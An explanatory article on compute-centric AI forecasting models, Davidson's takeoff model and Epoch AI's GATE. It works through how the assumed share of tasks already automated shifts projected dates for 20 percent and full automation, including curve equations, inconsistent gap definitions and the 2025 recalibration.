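# How the assumed share of tasks already automated affects projected AI arrival dates

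## What do these models predict, and where does the initial share enter?

Compute-centric models of AI progress are simulations that link what AI can do to the amount of computation used to train it. The modeller makes assumptions about spending, chips and algorithms, calculates how fast training computation grows, and projects when AI could do a given fraction of paid work. Tom Davidson published one such model in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) while working for the funder Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. The research organisation Epoch AI published another, GATE, in 2025. Both models start by assuming that AI already does some small share of this work, but nobody knows that share precisely.

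Suppose two forecasters run the same model and disagree only about whether AI can do 1 percent or 10 percent of tasks today. How much their projected dates for full automation differ depends on how they use those figures. If each enters the figure as the model's initial share (the fraction of tasks already automated when the simulation starts) without changing the amount of computation that full automation requires, the two dates should be close together. If each uses the figure to work out how much computation full automation requires, the dates can be years apart.

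### Effective compute and the share of tasks

The basic unit is the FLOP, a floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step on a computer. Counting FLOP alone misses something, because better algorithms get the same ability out of fewer of them. Davidson therefore works with effective compute: physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms relative to a base year, which in his case is 2020. If algorithms in 2025 were ten times as efficient as those of 2020, a training run of 1e24 FLOP (a 1 followed by 24 zeros) would count as 1e25 effective FLOP. For the largest training run in any year,

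effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent.

Since the factors multiply, their growth rates add. In a worked example from Davidson's longer *Takeoff speeds report*, spending grows at 30 percent a year and the other two factors at 40 percent each. These are continuous rates, so effective compute grows at 110 percent, or about half an order of magnitude (OOM, a factor of ten) a year. If some weak AI needs 1e30 effective FLOP and full automation needs 1e36, the distance is 6 OOMs and crossing it takes about 13 years. Much of what follows divides a distance by a speed in the same way, with complications.

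The models also need a measure of how much AI can do. Davidson counts cognitive tasks, meaning any part of a job that a person could do remotely or does with the brain. This includes a plumber's reasoning about where a leak is, but not turning the wrench. He weights each task by its share of total earnings in 2020, multiplying the hours each person spent on the task by their hourly pay, adding up the results, and dividing by everyone's total earnings. World output is about $100 trillion a year and roughly half of it goes to labour, so 1 percent of tasks corresponds to about $500 billion a year and 20 percent to about $10 trillion. Davidson concedes that the share is hard to measure and that the economy keeps producing new tasks, which a list from 2020 leaves out.

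Davidson also requires that AI can perform the task "readily", meaning that organisations would find it profitable to do the engineering and rearrange their workflows around it, and could finish doing so within a year if they made it a priority. A system that could handle insurance claims only after the insurer had spent three years rebuilding its records would not meet this condition. For AI to readily *automate* the task, there must also be enough computing power to run as many copies as it takes to replace everyone now doing it. If AI could perform half of all tasks but the world had hardware for only one copy, it would automate next to nothing.

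The 20 percent date and the full-automation date are the years in which AI could readily automate 20 and 100 percent of tasks, whether or not employers have actually automated them. In a companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson guessed that AI would take about three years to go from being able to automate 20 percent of tasks to being able to automate all of them, but that actual deployment would take about ten years to go from 20 percent to more than 95 percent, provided people keep control of the AI.

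The initial share depends heavily on these definitions. Counting every task that a chatbot can manage in a demonstration gives a much larger number than applying the one-year test. Davidson applied the test strictly and concluded that AI could readily automate less than 1 percent of cognitive tasks, because valuations of the AI market then ran from $10 billion to $100 billion, and 1 percent would imply $500 billion.

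### From one threshold to two

Davidson built on *Bio Anchors*, a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, also for Open Philanthropy. Cotra used comparisons with biological systems and trends in machine learning to estimate how many FLOP it would have taken to train transformative AI (AI that speeds up economic growth about tenfold) with 2020 algorithms. She then projected how this requirement would fall as algorithms improve, and how the largest training run would grow as hardware gets cheaper and budgets increase. Her forecast for the arrival of transformative AI is the date when the largest training run meets the requirement.

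That framework has a single threshold, and nothing AI does before reaching it affects the projected date. Hardware and algorithms improve at preset rates, regardless of how capable AI already is. The model therefore neither includes nor needs an initial share of automated tasks.

Davidson added a lower threshold for two reasons. He wanted to know how long the world would have between AI with large economic effects and AI that can do everything, which requires a starting point. He also thought that weaker systems would do some of the research and attract investment, so AI that can do everything would arrive sooner. He set the lower threshold at AI that can readily perform 20 percent of tasks, and admitted that the number is fairly arbitrary. At 5 percent, a single success such as automated driving could be enough to reach the threshold, while by 50 percent AI might already be transforming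 the economy.

Davidson defines the effective FLOP gap, or compute gap, as the distance in OOMs between the training requirements at 20 percent and at 100 percent. He interpolates for the shares in between to get an automation curve, which maps effective compute to the share of tasks AI can do.

His central estimate of the full-automation requirement (T from here on) was 1e36 effective FLOP. He added one OOM to Cotra's median of 1e35, reasoning that doing every cognitive task is harder than transforming the economy. His central estimate of the gap was 4 OOMs, which puts the 20 percent threshold at 1e32, and he considered gaps of about 1 to 8 OOMs plausible.

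The evidence for a gap of 4 OOMs is thin, as Davidson says himself. Extrapolated scores on language benchmarks suggested that AI would need 4 or 5 OOMs more training to master some benchmarks than others, and real jobs vary more than benchmarks do, which supports a wide gap. The correlation between brain size and IQ among humans supports a narrow gap of perhaps 2 OOMs. The awkwardness of automating part of a job also supports a narrow gap, since partial automation would come shortly before full automation if fitting AI into a workflow is worth the trouble only once it can do nearly all of the work.

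AI capabilities at the time also helped set these numbers. The largest training run in 2022 used about 3e24 FLOP. With T at 1e36, the gap could therefore be at most just under 12 OOMs. Davidson judged that even a 300-fold scale-up, to about 1e27, would leave AI short of 20 percent, which lowered the maximum to 9 OOMs.

Davidson also tried a rough extrapolation. The value AI added to the economy had been doubling about every two years, while training runs had grown by about one OOM in the same period. If the systems of 2022 could readily add $500 billion a year, or 1 percent of tasks, then reaching 20 percent would take a little over four more doublings and therefore more than four OOMs, which puts that threshold above 3e28. This extrapolation infers a compute threshold from the initial share, though Davidson used it only as a loose lower bound.

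### The results of 2023

Epoch AI coded Davidson's model and put an adjustable version online, described in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. At each time step, the program calculates the effective compute of the largest training run and looks up the automated share of tasks on the curve. It assigns that share of production and research to AI, then updates algorithms, hardware and spending for the next step. Investment speeds up once AI can readily automate 6 percent of tasks, a point Davidson calls "wake-up".

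In the original central run AI could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks around 2036 and all of them around 2040. Other dates from the same project circulate too, and they differ because the runs behind them differ:

| Run of Davidson's model | Full-automation date |
|---|---|
| T of 1e36, gap of 4 OOMs, no credit for longer thinking time | 2044 |
| The same, with credit for longer thinking time | about 5 years earlier |
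| 10,000 runs with randomly drawn inputs, median | 2043 |
| The same, with the median T lowered to about 1e31 | late 2033 |

"Thinking time" means letting a trained system work longer on each problem, or generating many answers and keeping the best, to get results that would otherwise have needed a larger training run. Davidson thought this could shrink the training run needed for full automation by 1 to 3 orders of magnitude. That saves five years and brings the date close to the central run's 2040.

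Individual runs vary widely around the medians. In the 10,000 runs with T centred near 1e36, one in ten reached full automation before 2030, and one in five had not reached it by 2070. The online *Monte Carlo analysis* puts the chance of full automation before 2100 at 89 percent. Epoch AI's technical *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median of 2045 rather than 2043, so a difference of a year or two between published figures means little.

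The initial share enters Davidson's model most plainly in the random runs. The model has no separate setting for this share, which follows from T, the gap, the shape of the curve and the size of existing training runs. Some combinations give absurd results. If T is low and the gap is wide, the 20 percent threshold lies close to or even below training runs that have already happened, and the model implies that AI is already doing a good part of the world's work. Davidson therefore rejected and replaced any draw in which AI could already readily automate more than 1 percent of the economy or more than 5 percent of research and development. He kept T fixed in the redraws because Cotra had already adjusted her distribution for the fact that transformative AI did not look close. Only the other inputs changed, and the median gap shrank from 4 OOMs to 3.3.

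All of these projections were made in 2023. That year, the reviewer at the blog Astral Codex Ten already thought the model's wake-up date of about 2034 was far too late. A 2025 recalibration used faster measured growth and a higher initial share, which moved full automation to around 2030.

### GATE

GATE, short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, puts a similar automation curve inside a fuller model of the economy. *GATE* (2025) describes three modules. The first turns investment into effective compute, the second turns effective compute into a share of automated tasks and a supply of "digital workers" for each of those tasks, and the third turns automation into economic output, part of which is reinvested in AI. GATE differs most from Davidson's model in how it sets investment. Davidson chose growth rates for spending before and after wake-up. In GATE, a social planner chooses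 investment to maximize households' consumption over time. In the basic version the planner foresees the whole future, so automation that is years away can raise spending today. Ryan Greenblatt, who reviewed the paper, thought it showed better than earlier models how money earned from automation pays for more chip factories. However, the planner is a benchmark for an economy with very few frictions. Epoch AI describes the results as conditional forecasts, which hold if the assumptions do, rather than its own predictions, and has more confidence in the general patterns than in the numbers.

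### A free input, or evidence about T

In GATE, the initial share is a free input that the user sets alongside T and the gap in the equation for the automation curve. Epoch AI chooses its default value by solving for the share at which the model's spending on compute matches the fraction of output that the world actually spends on computing. This evidence affects only the initial share, so T stays at the value the user chose.

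If the two forecasters both set T at 1e36, full automation becomes possible when effective compute reaches that level, whatever AI could do at the outset. The forecaster who says 10 percent starts with more tasks automated, but if effective compute grows along the same path for both, their forecasts reach full automation in the same year. Their dates can differ only if the extra automation at the start makes effective compute grow faster, by raising output and investment or by speeding up research.

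Suppose two forecasters use their estimates of the share of tasks already automated to infer T, the effective compute needed for full automation. For illustration, both accept that the best existing systems used about 1e27 of effective compute, and that the 1 percent point on the automation curve lies 6 orders of magnitude (OOMs) below full automation and the 10 percent point 5 OOMs below. The forecaster who says 1 percent concludes that T is 1e33, and the one who says 10 percent concludes that it is 1e32. If effective compute grows by half an OOM a year, their dates are two years apart, before any feedback from automation. Davidson's random runs suggest a similar ratio, since lowering the median T by 5 OOMs brought the median date forward by almost ten years.

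When Davidson set out the best case for a slow transition in his 2023 report, he included the suggestion that one should use the gap to put a lower bound on T, whereas he had used T to put an upper bound on the gap. The suggested approach depends on the curve that converts a share of tasks into a distance in OOMs, which is among the least certain parts of these models. METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, named the relation between effective compute and the automation of real tasks and the measurement of algorithmic progress as the two key uncertainties behind AI timelines. A forecaster who infers T from today's share therefore faces uncertainty about both the curve and the share.

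## How do GATE's dates move when only the initial share changes?

T is a separate input in GATE, so changing only the initial share does not move the full-automation date if effective compute grows along the same path. But raising the initial share from 5 to 10 percent brings the date of 20 percent automation forward by a few months, and setting the share to 20 percent puts that date on the first day of the simulation. These direct effects exclude any extra investment or research that early automation might cause.

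Nobody appears to have published a GATE run that varies only the initial share. Most published results use the default settings. For example, Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that economic growth may exceed 20 percent a year once AI has automated 30 percent of tasks, but a single default run cannot show the effect of a different initial share. Epoch AI still says it plans to release a sensitivity analysis. The thresholds and dates below are therefore calculations from GATE's equations and published defaults, and nobody has checked them against the simulator.

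### The automation curve

GATE's automation curve has three parts. Up to a certain level of effective compute, the automated share stays at its initial value (f_init), however much compute grows. Above that level it rises in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, so every tenfold increase adds the same number of percentage points. It reaches 100 percent at T and stays there. The rise begins at T divided by 10^gap. With C for effective compute and logarithms to base 10, equation 13 of *GATE* amounts to this:

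- share = f_init, when C is at or below T / 10^gap
- share = f_init + (1 − f_init) × (log C − log T + gap) / gap, when C is between T / 10^gap and T
- share = 1, when C is above T

Solving the middle line for C gives the effective compute at which AI can do any share x above f_init:

log C(x) = log T − gap × (1 − x) / (1 − f_init)

The fraction at the end is the part of the initially unautomated work that AI still cannot do. It equals 1 when the rise begins and 0 at full automation. At full automation the second term, which contains f_init, is therefore zero, so C = T.

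On a graph of GATE's automation path, a higher initial share raises the left end of the sloping line but leaves the right end where it was, so the line gets flatter. An increase of five percentage points at the start of the rise shrinks to two and a half by the middle and to zero at T, so the date of full automation doesn't change. The whole line moves left, bringing that date forward, only if the user also lowers T.

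### Thresholds at the default settings

T defaults to 10^36.5 effective FLOP, with a range of 10^33 to 10^41. The initial share defaults to 10 percent, with a range of 5 to 20 percent. The simulation starts in early 2025, when the largest training run is 5e25 FLOP, or about 10^25.7. GATE measures algorithmic efficiency relative to 2025 (Davidson used 2020), so this run's effective FLOP is the same as its physical FLOP.

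Users set the gap through a "gap fraction", which is the gap divided by the distance in OOMs between the largest training run at the start and T. The default is 0.55, and the range is 0.4 to 0.8. The distance is 36.5 − 25.7 = 10.8 OOMs, so the default gap is about 5.9 OOMs and the rise begins at about 10^30.6. Epoch AI chose 0.55 by assuming that AI might start to automate substantially more work within about a decade, and that compute would grow by 5 OOMs in that time, to roughly 10^30.5. It concedes that the evidence for this parameter is weak.

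With these defaults, the formula gives the following thresholds, as powers of ten:

| Share of tasks AI can do | Initial share 5% | Initial share 10% | Initial share 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise begins | 30.56 | 30.56 | 30.56 |
| 20% | 31.50 | 31.22 | already met |
| 50% | 33.37 | 33.20 | 32.79 |
| 90% | 35.87 | 35.84 | 35.76 |
| 100% | 36.50 | 36.50 | 36.50 |

Doubling the initial share from 5 to 10 percent lowers the 20 percent threshold by 0.28 OOMs. How much earlier the threshold is crossed depends on how fast effective compute grows. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, the 2025 recalibration of Davidson's model, uses Epoch AI's updated figures to put growth at about 12-fold a year, or 1.08 OOMs. At that rate, the date moves three months earlier. It moves between six and seven months earlier at the 5 OOMs per decade behind GATE's default gap, and a little over eight months earlier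 at the roughly 2.5-fold annual growth in the original online version of Davidson's model.

Later milestones move less. With 12-fold growth, the same doubling of the initial share brings the 50 percent date forward by about two months and the 90 percent date by less than two weeks.

For the 20 percent threshold, the shift is always just under 5 percent of the gap, so a wider gap means a larger shift. If T and the gap fraction are both at the top of their ranges, the gap is 12.2 OOMs and the shift is 0.57 OOMs, which is still only about six months at 12-fold growth.

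In GATE, a higher initial share brings forward the date of 20 percent automation but doesn't change the date of full automation, so the interval between them gets longer. Again at 12-fold growth, the interval is about 4.6 years with an initial share of 5 percent and 4.9 years with 10 percent. This could mislead, because Davidson and others use the interval to measure how abrupt the transition is. By that measure, the transition looks slower with the higher initial share, although AI automates the last tasks on the same date in both runs.

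These small effects fit Epoch AI's reported experience with the model. Epoch AI names T, the gap fraction, and the returns to hardware and software research as the settings that matter most, and does not include the initial share among them. The current documentation leaves the initial share out of its table of automation parameters and mentions it only in an answer to a frequently asked question.

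### Longer thinking time

So far the comparison between the starting point and the thresholds has used the bare size of the training run. GATE's curve actually runs on a broader measure of capability, which gives credit for thinking time:

capability = largest training run × (inference multiplier)^(1/m)

The inference multiplier is the largest increase in running compute that still improves results, and m is the number of OOMs of running compute that can replace one OOM of training compute. By default, the multiplier is 10^5 and m is 2. Four of the multiplier's five OOMs come from running systems for longer. The fifth comes from undoing "overtraining", which means training a model for longer than necessary so that it needs less compute to run.

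With these values, capability is 10^2.5, or about 300, times the size of the training run. The run of 5e25 FLOP therefore counts as about 1.6e28, or 10^28.2, which puts the start of the rise 2.4 orders of magnitude away instead of 4.9. Full automation becomes possible with a training run of 10^34 FLOP. The multiplier is the same for every threshold, so it brings all the dates forward equally (by 2.3 years if training runs grow 12-fold a year) and does not change the difference between two GATE runs with different initial shares.

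Counting from the start of 2025 with constant growth, the dates are:

| Milestone | 12-fold growth a year | 5 OOMs per decade |
|---|---|---|
| Automation begins to rise | early 2027 | late 2029 |
| 20%, initial share 10% | late 2027 | early 2031 |
| 20%, initial share 5% | early 2028 | mid-2031 |
| 100%, any initial share | 2032 | 2041 |

The table is useful for comparing its rows. Changing the growth rate moves the full-automation date by nine years, while changing the initial share moves the 20 percent date by months. The dates themselves should not be read as forecasts. The first column requires effective compute to keep growing 12-fold a year for almost eight years, and GATE's simulator would not follow either column, because its planner chooses how much to invest. In the default run, the planner immediately puts about 20 percent of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, into AI development.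 Epoch AI's launch post for *GATE* lists this among the unrealistic predictions.

Longer thinking also takes more compute, which affects what "full automation" means here. If a task needs ten times as much training compute as the largest run so far, AI can still do it, but with 10^2 = 100 times the task's minimum runtime compute. The multiplier can go as high as 10^5. GATE's minimum for replacing one worker ranges from 10^15 FLOP a year for the easiest task to 10^24 for the hardest. So when capability first reaches T, replacing one person on the hardest task takes 10^29 effective FLOP a year. That is the yearly output of more than 3 million H100s, the Nvidia chips Epoch AI used as its benchmark, running 2025 algorithms. Better chips and algorithms would make this less expensive by then, as would larger training runs. Still, GATE's full-automation date is when AI *could* do every task at some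 price, whereas Davidson's "readily" test also requires that using it be profitable.

Tasks within the initial share never carry this surcharge. GATE treats them as needing no training compute, so AI can do them at minimum running cost from the start. A user who enters 10 percent instead of 5 therefore gives the simulated economy more of these tasks at the outset, and any feedback on growth in compute would begin with that larger stock.

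At some permitted settings, the multiplier also overrides the initial share. With a gap fraction of 0.8 and the other defaults unchanged, the automated share begins to rise at about 10^27.9, which the systems of early 2025 already exceed when thinking time is counted. By the formula, a user who set the initial share to 10 percent would start with about 13.5 percent.

### The jump at 20 percent

As the initial share increases from 5 percent towards 20, the 20 percent threshold falls towards the point where the rise begins. With an initial share of 19 percent, the threshold is 10^30.63, and AI reaches it a little over two years into the simulation with 12-fold growth. With an initial share of exactly 20 percent, AI meets the milestone at the start of the simulation.

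Raising the initial share from 5 percent to just under 20 percent brings the date forward by only about ten months, and raising it the rest of the way to 20 percent brings the date forward by another 2.2 years. With growth of 5 orders of magnitude per decade, the first increase brings the date forward by just under two years and the second by another 4.7 years.

The jump occurs because a run that starts at 20 percent is already at the milestone while a run that starts at 19 percent is just below it, not because progress is faster. In both runs, the automated share stays flat until capability reaches 10^30.6, then climbs along almost the same line and reaches 100 percent at the same time.

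This problem can easily arise because 20 percent is both the top of GATE's published range for the initial share and the milestone that Davidson made standard. It didn't affect Davidson's random runs because he capped the initial share at 1 percent, but GATE's range starts at 5 percent. A table comparing 20 percent dates across GATE's full range would show a difference of about three years between the two ends at 12-fold growth, and most of that difference would be an artefact of the milestone.

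One way around this is to ask when AI has added 10 percentage points to its initial share. That threshold is 10^31.19 with an initial share of 5 percent and 10^31.30 with 20 percent, so the higher initial share delays the milestone by a little over a month at 12-fold growth. This happens because the line is flatter. With less work left to automate over the same gap, each OOM of compute automates a smaller share of tasks. Another option is to use a milestone such as 50 percent, which is well above any initial share the range allows. Raising the initial share from 5 to 20 percent then brings the date forward by six or seven months, without any jump.

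### Two definitions of the gap

All of this takes equation 13 at its word, with the gap running from the point where automation begins to rise up to T. Elsewhere in *GATE*, Epoch AI defines it differently. Equation 37, which defines the gap fraction, is

gap fraction = [C(100%) − C(20%)] / [C(100%) − C(init)]

where C(x%) now stands for the *logarithm* of the compute needed to automate x percent of tasks, and C(init) for the logarithm of the largest training run at the start. Here the gap runs from 20 percent automation to full automation, as in Davidson's model.

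The text around the equation mostly fits the other definition. It describes the lower end of the gap as the compute needed for the least demanding tasks that AI cannot yet do, which is where the rise begins. With a gap fraction of 1, according to the text, automation would progress steadily from current training runs onwards. According to a footnote, the lower threshold can also be read as the point where AI automates 10 or 20 percent of tasks. Epoch AI repeats both versions in its current documentation, giving the beginning of the rise in words and 20 percent in the formula.

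The two definitions agree only if the initial share is 20 percent. For anything lower, they give the initial share different effects. Under equation 37, the 20 percent threshold is T minus the gap, or about 10^30.6 with the defaults, whatever the initial share. The straight line has to pass through that point and through 100 percent at T, and two points fix a line. For any share x above the initial one, the threshold is therefore

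log C(x) = log T − gap × (1 − x) / 0.8

and f_init has dropped out altogether. On this reading the initial share has no direct effect on any milestone above itself. It only determines how long the flat stretch lasts before it meets the line, and a higher initial share makes that stretch longer: the rise begins at 10^29.4 if the initial share is 5 percent, at 10^29.8 if it is 10 percent and at 10^30.6 if it is 20 percent. The jump survives, since an initial share of 20 percent still meets the milestone on day one.

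Raising the initial share from 5 to 10 percent directly shifts the 20 percent date by about three months under equation 13 and not at all under equation 37. Equation 13 is the better guide to what the simulator should do, because it is the function that turns compute into automation. But a user who converts a gap fraction into a gap has to choose between the equations, and that choice affects the date more than the initial share does. With an initial share of 10 percent, the 20 percent threshold is 10^31.2 under one equation and 10^30.6 under the other, a difference of about seven months at 12-fold annual growth.

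The default gap fraction also has a smaller discrepancy. It is 0.55 in Epoch AI's table in *GATE* and in the current documentation, but 0.52 in the heading of the paragraph that justifies it. The paragraph's arithmetic comes to 0.55, so 0.52 is probably left over from an earlier draft. Using 0.52 would shrink the gap from 5.9 to 5.6 OOMs and raise the 20 percent threshold by 0.29 OOMs, which would move the 20 percent date about as far as doubling the initial share does.

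### Checking this in the simulator

Effects this small are hard to confirm by running GATE twice with different initial shares. The model advances in one-year steps, so a three-month shift may not show up at all, or may show up as a full year if it moves the milestone into a different step. When the program distributes digital workers across tasks, it also divides the tasks into 20 blocks of 5 percentage points each, so going from 5 to 10 percent is a change of one block.

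The solver also adds errors. GATE has no exact solution, so the program starts from a guess about investment and the use of compute in every year and improves it step by step (gradient descent). It typically adjusts about 800 numbers together, five for each of 160 years. Changing the initial share restarts the search, and the second search may stop at a slightly worse plan than the first. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* mentions that GATE has over forty parameters and calls the solver "some clunky variant of gradient descent".

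Epoch AI built two checks into GATE. One solves the problem again using a much simpler set of investment plans. If a simple plan does better than the full one, the main search got stuck. The other changes how the model values very high consumption, where the search can fail to find improvements, and tests whether this leads to a better plan. These checks can catch a bad solution, but they weren't really designed to guarantee that dates are accurate to within a few months.

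Epoch AI also warns users that predictions become unreliable for certain ranges of the parameters, and advises anyone who gets an odd result to change the settings slightly and see whether the result changes a lot. Greenblatt, an outside reviewer, found the simulations slow, and one combination of settings he tried never finished. Another reviewer, whose comments Epoch AI published, thought the curves in the online version were too jagged and suggested smoothing them. Smoothing would make the graphs easier to read, but would make it harder to tell a real shift of a few months from noise.

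*GATE* advises extra caution in setting the gap. A gap below the recommended range can make automation "jumpy", and one far above it can make automation stagnate. Even permitted values can cause problems when the model runs in yearly steps. With T at 10^33 and a gap fraction of 0.4, the gap is only 2.9 OOMs. At 12-fold annual growth, AI would go from 10 to 100 percent of tasks in under three years, or about 33 percentage points per step. A 5-point difference in the initial share would be obscured by steps that large.

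A better test is to plot the automated share against the size of the largest training run, instead of against time, for two values of the initial share. GATE reports both quantities for every year. If the program follows equation 13, the two lines should start at different shares, begin to rise at the same training run size, and meet at full automation, however the planner invests. If they do, any difference between the two full-automation dates must come from how fast compute grew in each simulation, or from the solver.

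## What happens when today's share is used to infer the compute for full automation?

Davidson's model derives the initial share from its other inputs, so anyone who thinks AI can already do more than the model implies has to change T, the gap or the size of existing training runs. The 2025 recalibration changed T. It estimated what AI could already automate, used Davidson's curve to work out how far such a system was from full automation, and concluded that T was about 2e32 effective FLOP instead of 1e36. This change alone moved the model's full-automation date from 2040 to 2032.

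### Davidson's curve below 20 percent

To convert the size of a training run into an automated share, the program needs a compute threshold for every share of tasks. Davidson argued at length for only two thresholds, T and the one for 20 percent. The interpolation he describes in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* covers only the shares between those two.

Today's systems can presumably automate less than 20 percent of tasks. For that range, the compute thresholds come from a rule in an appendix to the *Takeoff speeds report*, which makes the compute gap between about 1 percent and 20 percent half as large as the gap between 20 percent and 100 percent. The central estimate for the upper gap is 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs), so the lower gap is 2 OOMs and the full range is 6. Davidson calls his method for filling in the curve "pretty hacky".

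The code applies the rule by dividing the gap into seven equal steps and continuing three and a half steps further down. With T at 1e36 and a gap of 4 OOMs, it gives these thresholds:

| Share of tasks | OOMs below T | Effective FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.0 | 10^30 |
| 5% | 5.4 | 10^30.6 |
| 10% | 4.9 | 10^31.1 |
| 20% | 4.0 | 10^32 |
| 50% | 2.3 | 10^33.7 |
| 100% | 0 | 10^36 |

The largest training run of 2022, at 3e24 FLOP, was more than 5 orders of magnitude below the bottom of this curve. The starting share is therefore practically zero, and it would be the same even if AI had been doing a noticeable amount of work in 2022, because the amount of work AI does is not an input to the program. Epoch AI's online version plots the automated share over time. With the default inputs, the share is negligible at first and reaches 1 percent only around 2029. Someone who believes that AI could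 already readily automate 1 percent of tasks in 2025 therefore disagrees with the default projection, even if they accept its date for full automation.

One minor exception is that Davidson assumes computers do a small percentage of software research from the start, to represent calculators and spreadsheets. He says in a footnote to the *Takeoff speeds report* that using a small percentage instead of zero doesn't materially affect the results.

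Davidson assumed that going from 1 to 20 percent of tasks takes half as much extra compute, in OOMs, as going from 20 to 100 percent. His best guess was that it takes at least about as much, but he used the shorter distance because the longer one ruled out too many scenarios. Suppose T is 1e30 and the gap from 20 to 100 percent is 4 OOMs. If the lower stretch is also 4 OOMs, AI could do 1 percent of tasks with a training run of 1e22. Developers had already done runs of 3e24, so the model would imply that AI could readily add far more than $500 billion a year to the economy, which didn't match AI revenues. Halving the lower stretch moves the 1 percent point up to 1e24 and removes most of the contradiction.

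The rule also reduces the compute assumed for the easiest tasks when a user raises it for the hardest ones, because the lower thresholds depend on the gap. If a user raises T from 1e36 to 1e39 and widens the gap to 7 OOMs, the 20 percent threshold stays at 1e32, but the bottom of the curve drops from 1e30 to about 10^28.5. The model then reaches 6 percent automation, the point where investment speeds up, about two and a half years sooner. It's hard to see why a discovery about the hardest tasks should bring that date forward. Defining the lower thresholds as fixed fractions of the 20 percent threshold would prevent this, so that 5 percent automation, for instance, would always take about a twenty-seventh of the compute of 20 percent.

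### Running the curve backwards

Davidson and Epoch AI both took T from the method of *Bio Anchors*, as *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) points out. That method barely takes into account what AI can do today. The recalibration instead derives T from three numbers.

The effective compute of the best systems of late 2024 comes to about 1e27 FLOP. Training Llama 3.1 405B, an openly released model from Meta, took roughly 3e25 physical FLOP, based on the standard formula of 6 × number of parameters × amount of training data. If algorithms became about three times as efficient every year after 2022, the base year, that is worth about 5e26 effective FLOP. OpenAI and Anthropic have not published the sizes of o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the recalibration uses guesses based on the companies' prices, which give 1e27 effective FLOP for o1 and 5e26 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

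The recalibration assumes that these systems could automate 2.5 percent of tasks in AI research and development, not in the whole economy, with a range of 1 to 10 percent. The evidence is indirect, since neither of the two main findings is a percentage of tasks. In tests by METR, AI systems matched human researchers who had about four hours for the same engineering problems, and AI researchers interviewed by Epoch AI expected software engineering to account for most automation of their work in the short term. As a rough check on whether 1 percent is plausible, tools that do 1 percent of the job of a researcher who costs $500,000 a year should be worth about $5,000 a year to that researcher. The recalibration's author suspects that researchers would pay more than that, but he admits that the range is hard to ground in data.

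The last number is the distance to full automation. Davidson's rule puts 6 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of compute between automating 1 percent of tasks and automating 100 percent. The recalibration starts its curve at 1.25 percent, because doubling 1.25 four times gives exactly 20. Those four doublings span 2 OOMs, or half an OOM each, so a system at 2.5 percent is one doubling above the start and 5.5 OOMs below T, the compute needed for full automation.

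Adding 5.5 orders of magnitude to 1e27 gives 3e32, and adding them to 5e26 gives a little under 2e32. The published figure is 2e32, so the calculation seems to have started from the lower estimate. The discrepancy changes the projected arrival date by only about three months at 12-fold annual growth.

The recalibration's 12-fold annual growth (against 2.5-fold in the original model) combines two findings by Epoch AI: the physical compute in large training runs was growing four- to fivefold a year, and algorithmic efficiency about threefold. Applying the new T and the faster growth separately and together gives four dates:

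| T | Growth in effective compute | Full automation |
|---|---|---|
| 1e36 | original | 2040 |
| 2e32 | original | 2032 |
| 1e36 | updated | late 2034 |
| 2e32 | updated | late 2028 |

Lowering T moves the projected date eight years earlier at the old growth rate but only six at the new one, because compute that grows faster takes less time to cross the same number of OOMs. Faster growth moves the date a little over five years earlier with the old T and a little over three with the new one. The lower T therefore accounts for more of the total change, regardless of which change is applied first. The recalibration attributes about half of the total to faster growth, but its own dates imply roughly 30 to 45 percent.

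The 2032 date helps show the effect of T, but the scenario behind it is inconsistent. The new T is based on the claim that AI systems had reached 1e27 effective FLOP by late 2024. The simulated systems start at 3e24 in 2022 and grow 2.5-fold a year, so by late 2024 they would have had only between 2e25 and 5e25. They would have needed another three or four years to reach 1e27, the size at which, according to the recalibration, AI can automate 2.5 percent of AI research. Only the run with both changes has systems reaching roughly that size at about the right time.

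### What a different share would do to the date

If every doubling of the share covers half an OOM, the inference reduces to one line (valid up to a share of 20 percent, with logarithms to base 10 unless marked):

log T = 27 + 6 − 0.5 × log₂(share / 1.25%)

The first two terms add up to 33, which is log T for someone who thinks the systems of late 2024 could automate 1.25 percent. Each doubling of the share above that takes off half an OOM. Dividing the distance by a constant growth rate gives the time to full automation, counted from the end of 2024:

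| Share at 1e27 | Distance to T | T | Years at 12-fold growth | Years at 2.5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 7.2 OOMs | 10^34.2 | 6.6 | 18.0 |
| 1.25% | 6.0 OOMs | 10^33.0 | 5.6 | 15.1 |
| 2.5% | 5.5 OOMs | 10^32.5 | 5.1 | 13.8 |
| 10% | 4.5 OOMs | 10^31.5 | 4.2 | 11.3 |
| 15% | 4.2 OOMs | 10^31.2 | 3.9 | 10.6 |

These figures include only direct effects. The run that gave late 2028 has a date about a year earlier than the 2.5 percent row at 12-fold growth, mostly because the program lets automation and rising investment speed up progress along the way.

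The recalibration describes its results as "somewhat robust" to the estimate of current automation. That is fair at 12-fold growth, where raising the estimate eightfold, from 1.25 to 10 percent, moves the arrival date by 1.4 years. But most of that robustness comes from the growth rate. At the model's original 2.5-fold growth, the same change moves the date by 3.8 years. The recalibration also predicts that growth will slow, because at the current pace training runs would cost hundreds of billions of dollars by around 2030, and each year of slower growth makes the initial share matter more.

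According to the recalibration, a share outside its range, such as 0.25 or 15 percent, would substantially shift the predictions. In the table, a share of 0.25 percent delays the central case at 12-fold growth by about a year and a half, and 15 percent brings it forward by a little over a year. These shifts are small compared with the eleven years between late 2028 and 2040, but large for a forecast that puts full automation only four or five years away.

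Most of the drop in T comes from moving the bottom of the curve, not from choosing 2.5 percent. Davidson's original inputs put the bottom at 1e30, 3 OOMs above the systems of late 2024. Moving it down to 1e27, so that the curve includes those systems, lowers T from 1e36 to 1e33. Going from 1.25 to 2.5 percent lowers T by only another half an OOM. A forecaster who accepts the method therefore accepts most of the change in the projected date, before choosing a percentage.

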